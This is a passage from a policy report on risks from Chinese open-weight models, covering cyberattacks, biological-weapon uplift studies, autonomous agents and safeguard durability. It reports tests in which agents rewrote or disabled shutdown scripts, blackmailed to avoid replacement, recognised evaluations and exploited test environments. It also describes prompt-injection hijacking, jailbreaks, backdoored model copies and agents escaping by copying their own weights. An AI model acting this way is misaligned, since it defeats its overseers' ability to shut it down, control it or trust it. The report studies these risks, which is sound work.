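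ARTEX shows how little a developer can do after publishing code. The FBI says that copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available after the developer withdrew the code. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

### How defenders use the same models

The clearest case of defensive use is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, in which it used GLM-5.2 after American models refused to help. Investigators have to study malicious code to learn what an intruder did, and their requests can look much like those of someone who wants to use the code.

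Investigators can also run an open model on their own machines, so they don't have to send another company evidence from a break-in, which can contain stolen passwords and customers' data.

The Korean attacks may increase demand for such models. Korean rules separate financial firms' internal networks from outside ones, which limits their use of outside AI services. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the country's chief financial regulator told parliament that firms had no choice but to use AI against AI-assisted attacks, and that the government was considering easing those rules. A bank could instead run an open model inside its separated network to look for missing updates and forgotten systems, without any outside connection. Cheap models suit this work, as they suit criminals, because a large company has far more systems than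 its security staff can check by hand. Someone still has to fix what the model finds, and Korean firms had failed to meet basic requirements despite repeated warnings.

The benefit of open models to defenders also depends on what closed services offer them. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. If closed services could approve a victim's investigators within hours, defenders would need open models less. Until then, a ban on capable open models would take a working tool away from defenders while many attackers kept their copies.

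Nobody has counted the break-ins that defenders have prevented with Chinese models, so we cannot say whether the models help defenders more than attackers. They might do so for organisations that maintain their systems well, but probably not for the many that leave known weaknesses unrepaired, because a cheap attacking agent can find those weaknesses first.

### From cybercrime to catastrophe

Even thousands of thefts like those in Korea would not amount to a global catastrophe. North Korean groups stole billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2026), and the financial system kept working. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. That attack, carried out without help from modern AI, also fell far short of a global catastrophe.

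An attacker would have to get through several difficult stages to cause harm on that scale through a power or water system. They would need to break into a company's office network, reach the separate systems that control physical equipment, and understand that equipment well enough to cause lasting damage. They would then have to repeat this at many sites while engineers tried to restore service. Equipment differs between sites, and staff can operate some of it by hand. A blackout lasting a few days can kill people, but threatening civilisation would probably take months without power across several countries. Destroying large transformers could cause an outage that long, because replacements can take more than a year to arrive.

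A model that helps with only one stage has a limited effect on the total risk. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of success at each of four stages:

- With no help from AI, its chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000.
- If a model raises the chance at the first stage to 40%, the total becomes 4 in 10,000.
- If a model raises the chance at every stage to 40%, the total becomes 256 in 10,000.

The stages of a real attack are not independent, and these percentages are invented. But the calculation shows why it matters whether AI can help with the later stages or only with the initial break-in.

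Most of the public evidence concerns breaking into systems. ARTEX works best against neglected systems at the edge of an organisation, and the FBI describes its traffic as noisy, which gives defenders a chance to notice it. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive-hacking company Twenty, said that attackers who use such tools gain speed by "trading off on stealth" and on depth. A catastrophic attack on infrastructure would need both stealth and depth. In 2024 American agencies reported that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept hidden access to some infrastructure companies for at least five years, which takes patience that the attackers in these AI campaigns have not shown.

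People also still direct most of the work. Vapor Panda's operators chose targets and stepped in for important decisions. CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at fewer than 5% of the organisations targeted. Microsoft similarly concluded that North Korean groups use AI heavily but have not made their operations fully autonomous, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026).

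Two incidents suggest that AI could come to help with the harder stages. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure reported that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its network in September. The agent used two previously unknown flaws and went from first access to full control of a system in 12 minutes. The institute identified the tool as ARTEX, but press reports do not say which model it used. In the other incident, attackers using ARTEX compromised a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers. The FBI reported this access but did not report mass destruction. Attacking a shared supplier can reach many organisations at once, and attacking a backup supplier could also make it harder for them to recover.

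An attack on the financial system would face similar obstacles. To cause a lasting collapse, an attacker would have to corrupt or block payment records at many large institutions and ruin their backups. The Korean attacker stole customer data from supporting systems, so the case gives little evidence that current models can do this.

Cyberattackers can help a state build weapons by stealing designs and money, although breaking into a defence contractor's office network does not give them control of a weapon. *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign*, an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how the group Andariel used ransomware against American healthcare organisations to pay for spying that served North Korea's nuclear and defence programmes. Microsoft, which calls the group Onyx Sleet, lists it among the users of ARTEX. If cheap models let Andariel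 steal more, they could raise the risk of nuclear war, though only slightly and through many intermediate steps.

Motive also limits the danger. Criminals generally want money, and a long blackout would bring a huge police and military response without earning them more. The states most able to attack infrastructure have their own specialists and reasons to fear retaliation, so an open model probably changes their decisions little. A model would add most to the abilities of people who want mass destruction but lack the skill to cause it. They would need one that could carry out both the early and later stages of an attack, with no provider able to cut off their access.

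No open model has publicly shown that ability. The closest result from a closed model is the success of OpenAI's Astra models on Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. If Chinese developers remain four to seven months behind in cyber, an open model could match that result in the first half of 2027. Such a model would bring an attacker much closer to breaking into well-defended organisations. But the simulated network has no power station to damage, so success on it would be little evidence of whether the attacker could keep the electricity off for months.

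## How much do Chinese open models help someone trying to make a biological weapon?

Nobody has directly measured how much Chinese open models help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The closest evidence comes from American models from mid-2025, which helped beginners a great deal with biology problems on a computer but only slightly, if at all, in a laboratory. The best Chinese open models have probably since overtaken those models.

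Biological weapons feature heavily in estimates of catastrophic misuse because a contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker. A hacker has to break into each bank separately, and a chemical weapon harms only people near where it is released, whereas a contagious agent could reach every country from a single release. But a pandemic would have to be far worse than recent ones to count as a global catastrophe. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population.

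A model's popularity matters much less for biological weapons than for cybercrime, because one person with one copy is enough, and that person can pick whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

### From intent to a weapon

An attacker has to want mass death, settle on a plan, obtain biological material and equipment, produce the agent and release it, all before the police notice or an accident ends the project. A language model can advise on every stage, but it cannot provide the motive, the money or the hands-on skill. Planning depends mostly on knowledge, which models supply well. Production also takes skills such as keeping cells alive and noticing when they look unhealthy. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, because people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. Materials and equipment cost money, and some suppliers check who is buying.

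These barriers have kept the number of capable people small. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that publicly available models now threaten to turn amateurs into capable attackers. That argument relies on test scores, so its strength depends largely on whether a high score leads to success in a laboratory.

### Good answers and failed experiments

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed with 57 expert virologists. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common public benchmarks for biological risk. The test's 322 questions concern practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that expert virologists with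 internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. SecureBio (2026) tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April, and it scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models help biology novices, which a model's own score doesn't show. The novices worked on eight sets of difficult problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks under one condition or the other. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also taken four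 of the tests, and the novices with models beat them on three.

The cohorts were small and participants knew their condition, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so many users were not getting the best answers the models could give.

The laboratory results look very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic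 sequence, and the only virus involved was a harmless one common in research.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but even that difference could have been chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

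The trial therefore suggests that a very large effect on single tasks is unlikely, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models also got further. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so some might have succeeded with more time.

Small gains could also multiply over a longer project. If a project had five independent stages and a model raised the chance of success 1.4-fold at each, the total chance would rise more than fivefold. If the effect at each stage were at the top of its plausible range, the total chance would rise more than a hundredfold, and at the bottom it would fall by over three-quarters. But the stages are not independent, because someone good at one tends to be good at the next, and participants in the trial did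 not have to link the tasks into a whole project.

The two studies used many of the same models, so the tasks and the users' abilities can explain more of the gap than differences between models can. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and a beginner may not know enough to spot the mistake or ask a better question. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it. Using the models more did not make people more likely to succeed at growing cells.

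Trained biologists have the knowledge and manual skill that the novices lacked, but no published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps them. AI did help with written protocols in Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those who had the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best protocols were not fully workable.

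### What testers know about Chinese models

All of that evidence concerns American models. Testers of Chinese models have mostly measured what the models know and how willing they are to answer. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks.

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, is a broader comparison. It gave 14 models a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A higher score counts as safer. The table shows eight of the models.

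| Model | Developer | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 93.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Alibaba | 63.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 54.4 |

These scores are a poor measure of the danger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near the bottom, although Anthropic guards its models against biological misuse more heavily than most companies do. It probably could answer the questions and did not treat a multiple-choice quiz as harmful. A model can also score well because it lacks knowledge. If the score is the share of questions a model did not answer correctly, random guessing among four options would score 75%, and Kimi K2 Thinking must have refused or dodged many questions to reach 93%.

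Later Kimi models were easier to jailbreak. In July 2026, the security company Mindgard found that it could get Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to explain how to make biological weapons, according to the BBC's Vallance (2026), *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*. Moonshot began an internal review and said it was discussing the findings with Mindgard. The report does not show that the instructions would have worked, and the laboratory trial suggests that confident instructions often don't. But FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed that a jailbreak doesn't necessarily make a model less competent.

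Concordia AI now regularly tracks biological and chemical risks through a monitoring platform that covers models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. The main finding of its early 2026 report, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, was that safeguards against misuse were improving. This matters less for biology than for petty crime, because someone willing to work on a weapon for months can take a few days to remove a model's refusals.

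### When did open models reach the level that worried American companies?

American developers' precautions offer a rough yardstick. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The tests for that level ask whether a model can help people with little expertise through the main steps of making a biological threat, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Zhang, Knight and colleagues note that Anthropic's own uplift trials contributed to the decision, though earlier trials of this kind typically had only eight to ten participants. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models were dangerous, though neither had proved it.

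By CAISI's measure of overall ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 two months later. Chinese models could be further behind in biology, because a developer that trains on American models' outputs might learn less in a field where those models often refuse to answer. But SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in biology, which suggests that the difference is small. So by spring 2026, within about a year of Claude Opus 4's release, an open Chinese model had probably reached the level at which Anthropic and OpenAI first added special safeguards.

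Of the two developers at that level, OpenAI published safety documentation for GPT-5.2 that includes at least four biological and chemical tests, several of them on laboratory troubleshooting. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

### What the missing safeguard costs

The novices in the laboratory trial used models about as capable as those that first alarmed Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 itself. The filters were off, so their situation resembled that of someone with a downloaded model. The trial's modest result is therefore the best available estimate of how much the first Chinese open models at that level could help a beginner.

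For biological attacks, the marginal risk of open models can be written as:

expected extra successes = serious attempts × (chance with an unfiltered open model − chance with the best alternative)

Suppose 20 people or groups make a serious attempt in a decade, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without an open model. A model that raised that chance 1.4-fold would add 0.008 expected successes, while one that raised it tenfold would add 0.18, more than 20 times as much. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones to within a factor of ten. Still, the calculation shows why a modest uplift today and a large one in two years would call for very different policies.

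The best alternative to a Chinese open model may be a closed model, whose safeguards are far from perfect. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task but still gave part of the solution. Its three specialists judged that the model's caution probably limits how much it helps novices, but that it could still help experienced people plan. Closed models already offer some of the help that open ones do, particularly to experts.

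Closed services can also monitor their users. People in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over 39 sessions. If a monitoring system had only a 0.5% chance of flagging each prompt, and the chances were independent, it would flag about 99% of such users at least once. The chances are not independent in practice, because a careful user could make every prompt look like ordinary research, but a long project still gives a provider many opportunities to notice. Vallance reports that Anthropic said in 2026 it had disrupted attempts to use one of its models for activity that could support the development of biological weapons. Losing that chance to intervene probably accounts for most of the added risk from an open release, and training the model to refuse more reliably would not restore it.

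### Does the laboratory keep the danger small?

Sceptics point to how hard the physical work is. About 94% of the beginners failed to complete the core tasks, even though the researchers gave them a working laboratory, an inventory of materials and the DNA pieces they needed. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and buy everything without attracting attention. Many, but not all, companies that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer.

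Motive is even rarer, because few people want to kill indiscriminately and a pandemic would also harm the cause or population that most violent groups support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, plenty of money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. The cult turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

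In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One success cannot show how often such attempts work, since failed attempts at home are rarely documented, and his work was in chemistry rather than virology. But the laboratory trial gives the argument some support. Experts had expected most beginners to fail at growing cells because it depends so much on practice, but more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. Five of them completed all the core tasks without AI or a teacher in about 156 hours of laboratory time, and a determined person could spend much longer.

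The difficulty of laboratory work is therefore a good reason to think that the models of 2025 added little risk from beginners. It is less reassuring about trained people, who are fewer but already have the skills that the novices lacked. It may also become less reassuring over time. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate specialised biological software and automated laboratory equipment through whole projects. It suggests that this could make some capabilities more accessible. If machines did more of the handling, an attacker would need less practice, though suppliers would have a new opportunity to check customers before giving them access to the machines.

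On this evidence, Chinese open models have probably not yet added much to the chance of an engineered pandemic. They may still add more to catastrophic risk through biology than through cyberattacks, because even very successful cyberattacks rarely lead to deaths on a global scale.

Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and they published the results six months later, in February 2026. Chinese open models take about that long to catch up with closed ones, so by the time a careful trial shows that a closed model is dangerous in a novice's hands, an open model of similar ability may already be available to download.

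## What could go wrong when Chinese open models run as autonomous agents?

An agent with access to a company's email, code or servers can do damage without being told to. In tests, agents built on DeepSeek's models have disabled software meant to switch them off and stopped a program they had instructions to leave alone. The agents look more like they were persisting too far with a task than trying to escape human control, and Western models have failed similar tests. The main difference is that anyone can run a copy of the Chinese models, so no company can monitor all the copies or withdraw a faulty version.

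### How widely the models run

Chinese open-weight models held seven of the top ten places on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026, according to a Mozilla count that Hall cites. The ranking is by tokens, so it measures how much text the models process. Agents process a great deal because they usually reread the whole record of a task before each new step. If the record grows by 2,000 tokens a step, an agent processes about 2.55 million tokens over a 50-step task, though the finished record is only 100,000 tokens long. A few thousand busy agents can therefore count for more in the ranking than a very large number of people asking short questions.

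The ranking leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. It also leaves out copies that companies run on their own machines, which understates that share. Whatever the true share, the volume is large. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, said that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week after its release on 17 October, more than any other model, according to AsiaOne. If all of those tokens had come from 50-step tasks like the one above, the model would have carried out about 13 million of them that week.

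The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining why American companies adopt Chinese models. They sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that the models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. Three companies are a small sample, but a full count may be impossible because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and its customers may never learn where the model came from.

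Neither source shows how much companies elsewhere use these models. Low prices probably matter even more to buyers in poorer countries, so companies there could use them more.

### What happens when someone tries to switch an agent off

The shutdown rates of 40% without the provider's filters and 12% with them come from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but could not review, change or block the findings.

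*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the model worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off once it finished its task. In one run, the model rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

Faisal notes that the public summary does not give the number of cases. This matters because four cases out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The model also showed signs of recognising a test in 80% of the runs without filters. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might behave better when it detects a test, or it might play along with a scenario it takes to be fiction. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level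 within a few months.

Fangcun AI's tests give a better idea of why agents resist shutdown. V4.1 Flash-1017 disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests when it was only warned that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek and used the public service. It too found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

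American models have done similar things. Outsource Accelerator's *Concerns raised as AI models rewrite their own code to avoid shutdown* describes tests of an OpenAI model by the nonprofit Palisade Research. The broadest comparison on identical tests is an older, harsher one from 2025, in which Anthropic gave 16 models the role of an agent at an invented company, with the goal of serving American interests. The company was changing direction and planned to replace the model, which could prevent its replacement only through blackmail. The table shows results for six of the models, as reproduced by Sluijs.

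| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80 |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12 |

DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved no more often than the American closed models, and Meta's open model misbehaved far less often than any of them. Anthropic designed the scenario so that misbehaving was the only way out, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use. They are still evidence against the idea that Chinese models are especially likely to misbehave as agents.

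Fangcun found that DeepSeek's newer models have improved on blackmail scenarios. Some of that improvement may come from the models recognising the tests, since Concordia found that V4 Pro often identified the Agentic-Misalignment benchmark, which is based on Anthropic's research, as a test.

### Manipulation and hijacking

In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepSight project, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's safety in one area of extreme risk poorly predicted its safety in others. No model led in every category, and even top-ranking models failed badly on particular risks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, came last on manipulation. A company choosing a model for an agent that will negotiate or write to customers would learn little from the model's overall safety score.

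Concordia's results for V4 Pro were mixed. The model's attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also avoided persuasion on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor did, but still clearly less often than the other models in the comparison.

Attackers can hijack an agent even if it has no tendency to misbehave on its own. They hide instructions in an email, calendar event or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. CAISI tested this in a simulated workplace with four malicious tasks, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

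CAISI then used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the American closed ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. As in CAISI's safeguard tests, only the American models had their providers' filters on, which may explain part of their advantage.

Open weights also let attackers run the same kind of automated search against their own copy of a model for weeks without anyone seeing the failed attempts. They can then send the attack that works to every company using that model. With a closed model, the provider has a chance to notice thousands of similar attempts and adjust its filters.

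### What changes when nobody runs the model centrally

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could search the records of millions of past runs for similar behaviour. When thousands of companies run a model separately, nobody has such records, and rare failures are hard to recognise without them.

Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 run out of 100,000. A provider handling 10 million runs would see about 100 cases, which is enough to reveal a pattern. If instead 1,000 companies each handled 10,000 runs on their own copies, about 905 of them would see no cases, about 90 would see one, and about five would see more. Most of the companies that saw a case would probably treat it as a glitch, and none would have a duty to tell the others.

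Monitoring is completely absent only for copies that companies run themselves. Much of the use on OpenRouter goes through businesses that host models for others, and these hosts could look for patterns among their own customers. But several hosts may serve the same model, so each would see only part of the evidence.

Warnings can also come too late for the developer to fix every copy of a model. Concordia published its findings on V4 Pro 0813 on 25 November, 15 weeks after the release. By then DeepSeek had replaced V4 Pro with a newer model, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. DeepSeek can stop offering a model on its own service, but it cannot remove or repair anyone else's copy. Once someone shares a way around the safeguards, it can therefore keep working indefinitely, as Struppek and colleagues point out. Testing before release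 would avoid the delay. Tencent had Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026).

The House committees compare the problem to Chinese telecommunications equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks. A renamed model inside another company's software is much harder to find than a radio on a mobile phone mast, and the committees estimate that replacing the model can take months.

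Many circulating copies also differ from the model that testers examined. A programmer known as antirez compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash to about 81 gigabytes, small enough for a computer with 96 gigabytes of memory. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, 42ailab offers users in China a copy of that version and says it made neither the model nor the compressed version. Nothing suggests that this copy is unsafe, but compression reduces the precision of the weights and can change how a model behaves.

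Lindy, which sells AI assistants, found when choosing a DeepSeek model for its product that the same model could score differently depending on which company hosted it. Lindy's best guess was that some hosts used compressed versions or had technical faults. If a model's ability varies between hosts, its tendency to resist shutdown could vary too. Before testing GLM-5.2, CAISI checked that its copy matched Z.ai's published scores, but that check would not reveal a change in behaviour that appears only when someone tries to stop the agent.

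Some changes could be deliberate. A draft paper on AI security policy from Educated Guesswork (2026) warns that locally run models may behave maliciously if untrusted third parties trained them. Someone could publish a useful, cheap version of a popular model that behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. The original developer would not be involved and might never find out.

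A flaw in the original weights is a different problem because every company using the model shares it. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, about ten companies will have a failure, at different times. If all the risk comes from one shared flaw that a single event can trigger everywhere, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but when all the companies fail on the same day, none can provide backup for the others.

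Closed models concentrate risk in the same way, perhaps more so, since a few companies serve most of the market. But OpenAI or Anthropic can correct a fault for all its customers within hours. With an open model, each company has to hear about the fault and fix its own copy. Companies do give their agents different instructions, tools and permissions, which provides some protection because a flaw that does serious damage in one system may have no effect in another.

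Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) pointed out that Concordia's results raise questions for companies that prefer to host models themselves. Many do so to protect their data, but they then have to supply their own filters and monitoring.

### Scheming, obedience or error?

Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. If an agent resists shutdown, scheming would be the most alarming explanation, because a scheming agent could behave well until it had enough access to cause serious harm.

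Most of the evidence fits the simpler explanation that training rewarded these agents for finishing tasks, and they keep going when they should stop. An agent with a strong aim of staying on would have reason to ignore an instruction to allow shutdown, yet Fangcun's agent nearly always complied. An agent trying to hide what it was doing would also be unlikely to print "shutdown suppressed". When V4.1 Flash stopped another agent's program against instructions, it did so to free up memory for its own task. Concordia also saw V4 Pro search directly for answers and exploit weaknesses in the test environment, and DeepSeek has described similar behavior by its agents in training. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the July break-in.

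Other failures happen when an agent obeys the wrong person, for example by following deceptive instructions or instructions in a stranger's email. Agents will also make plain mistakes, and companies may make these more likely by overestimating a model. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on some agent-based tests than the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report suggested. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did well in Lindy's internal tests but failed almost immediately with real users.

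None of this rules out scheming, because a scheming model that recognised a test would also comply when told to allow shutdown, and these models often recognise tests. Still, Concordia found that V4 Pro had limited ability to act covertly over long periods, so any scheming by that model would probably be clumsy.

What would help depends on the explanation. If the agent is merely too persistent, a company can tell it clearly to accept shutdown, which Fangcun's results suggest works most of the time. The company can also deny the agent permission to edit the shutdown script. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the agent's permissions and the isolated environment it runs in. Those measures would also limit a scheming agent, but the company would have to assume that the agent was looking for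 a way around them.

### Could a weaker agent cause a catastrophe?

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of a national emergency. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. If the failures in Concordia's and Fangcun's tests had happened at a real company, most would have been deviations. Only strict loss of control, or a very bad case of bounded loss of control, would amount to a global catastrophe.

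The best argument that defenders would contain an agent built on today's Chinese models is that they have better tools, and the agent would have to keep beating them. Concordia rated V4 Pro below both the best closed models and the best open ones in all five areas it tested. V4 Pro could help a person exploit vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself, and it had little ability to copy or improve itself. Defenders can use stronger models to find weaknesses first and to watch for intruders. A runaway agent would also need computers, whose owners can switch them off, and most laptops have far too little memory to run even the compressed version of V4 Flash.

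The best counterargument is that an agent only has to find a poorly defended system, and the Korean inspections found many of those in banking, where security ought to be good. Educated Guesswork argues that AI currently favours attackers and may continue to do so for some time, and that nobody knows how to secure agents completely. An agent inside a company also starts with passwords and permissions, so stronger defences around the network would not keep it out.

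Open weights also make escape easier. To copy itself outside its developer's control, a closed model would have to steal its own weights, which companies guard closely, whereas an agent running on an open model could download its weights. The agent would still need somewhere to run the copy, but deleting the original would not stop the copy.

Being behind also gives only temporary protection. With a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, an open model could match OpenAI's July agents by early 2027. OpenAI took about ten days to notice what those agents had done, even with a large security staff and detailed records. A small company running a downloaded agent might take much longer.

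A single runaway agent seems more likely than not to be contained as long as the most capable models remain under their developers' control. It could do a lot of damage before anyone stopped it, but to cause a permanent loss of control it would have to survive a determined effort by governments and companies with stronger systems. This argument fails if those stronger systems are also out of control, but then the Chinese agent is no longer the main problem.

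Containment is less reassuring if people hand over control gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge this way, as models gain influence over economic, social and other decisions. If hospitals, ports and power companies all came to depend on agents built from the same weights, a shared flaw could disrupt many of them at once, and switching off the agents could interrupt essential services. Defenders with a more capable model could find the flaw quickly, but they would still have to locate the copies and persuade thousands of operators to replace them. Even agents without frontier capabilities could create this problem if they were cheap and reliable enough for people to stop checking their work.

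## Can a developer's safety work reduce risk once its weights are public?

Safety work can reduce risk from a model whose weights are public, but the developer has to do nearly all of it before publishing them. Afterwards, the developer can follow reports of misuse, warn users and release a better version, but it cannot alter the copies people already have. People who download the weights can easily remove refusal training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works much better, at least in biology, and keeping the weights private works until another developer publishes an equally capable model.

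### Building safety into the weights

Refusal training leaves the dangerous ability in the weights, which is why stripping GLM-5.3's refusals reportedly cost only about $1,200.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by simulating tampering during training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile further training, where each step makes a small adjustment to the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested that method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attack could defeat it. They warned that such safeguards can easily look more durable than they are. Attackers also have no time limit for finding an attack that the developer didn't think to test.

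A developer can instead try to stop the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using automated filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and the models did no worse in unrelated subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,000 books, whereas methods applied after training had mostly failed within a few dozen steps.

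This is the most encouraging result so far for open models, because an attacker would have to find the missing material and pay to train the model on it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, so an agent with web search might regain much of what the filter removed. MiniMax's latest model has about 400 times as many parameters as the filtered models, and a larger model may learn more from the few documents that a filter misses.

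In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with documents that data filters miss. They steered what a model learned about a chosen subject into a particular set of its parameters, then deleted those parameters. They tested this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with ordinary biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring it after a standard unlearning method. Nobody knows whether that advantage would hold in a model the size of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

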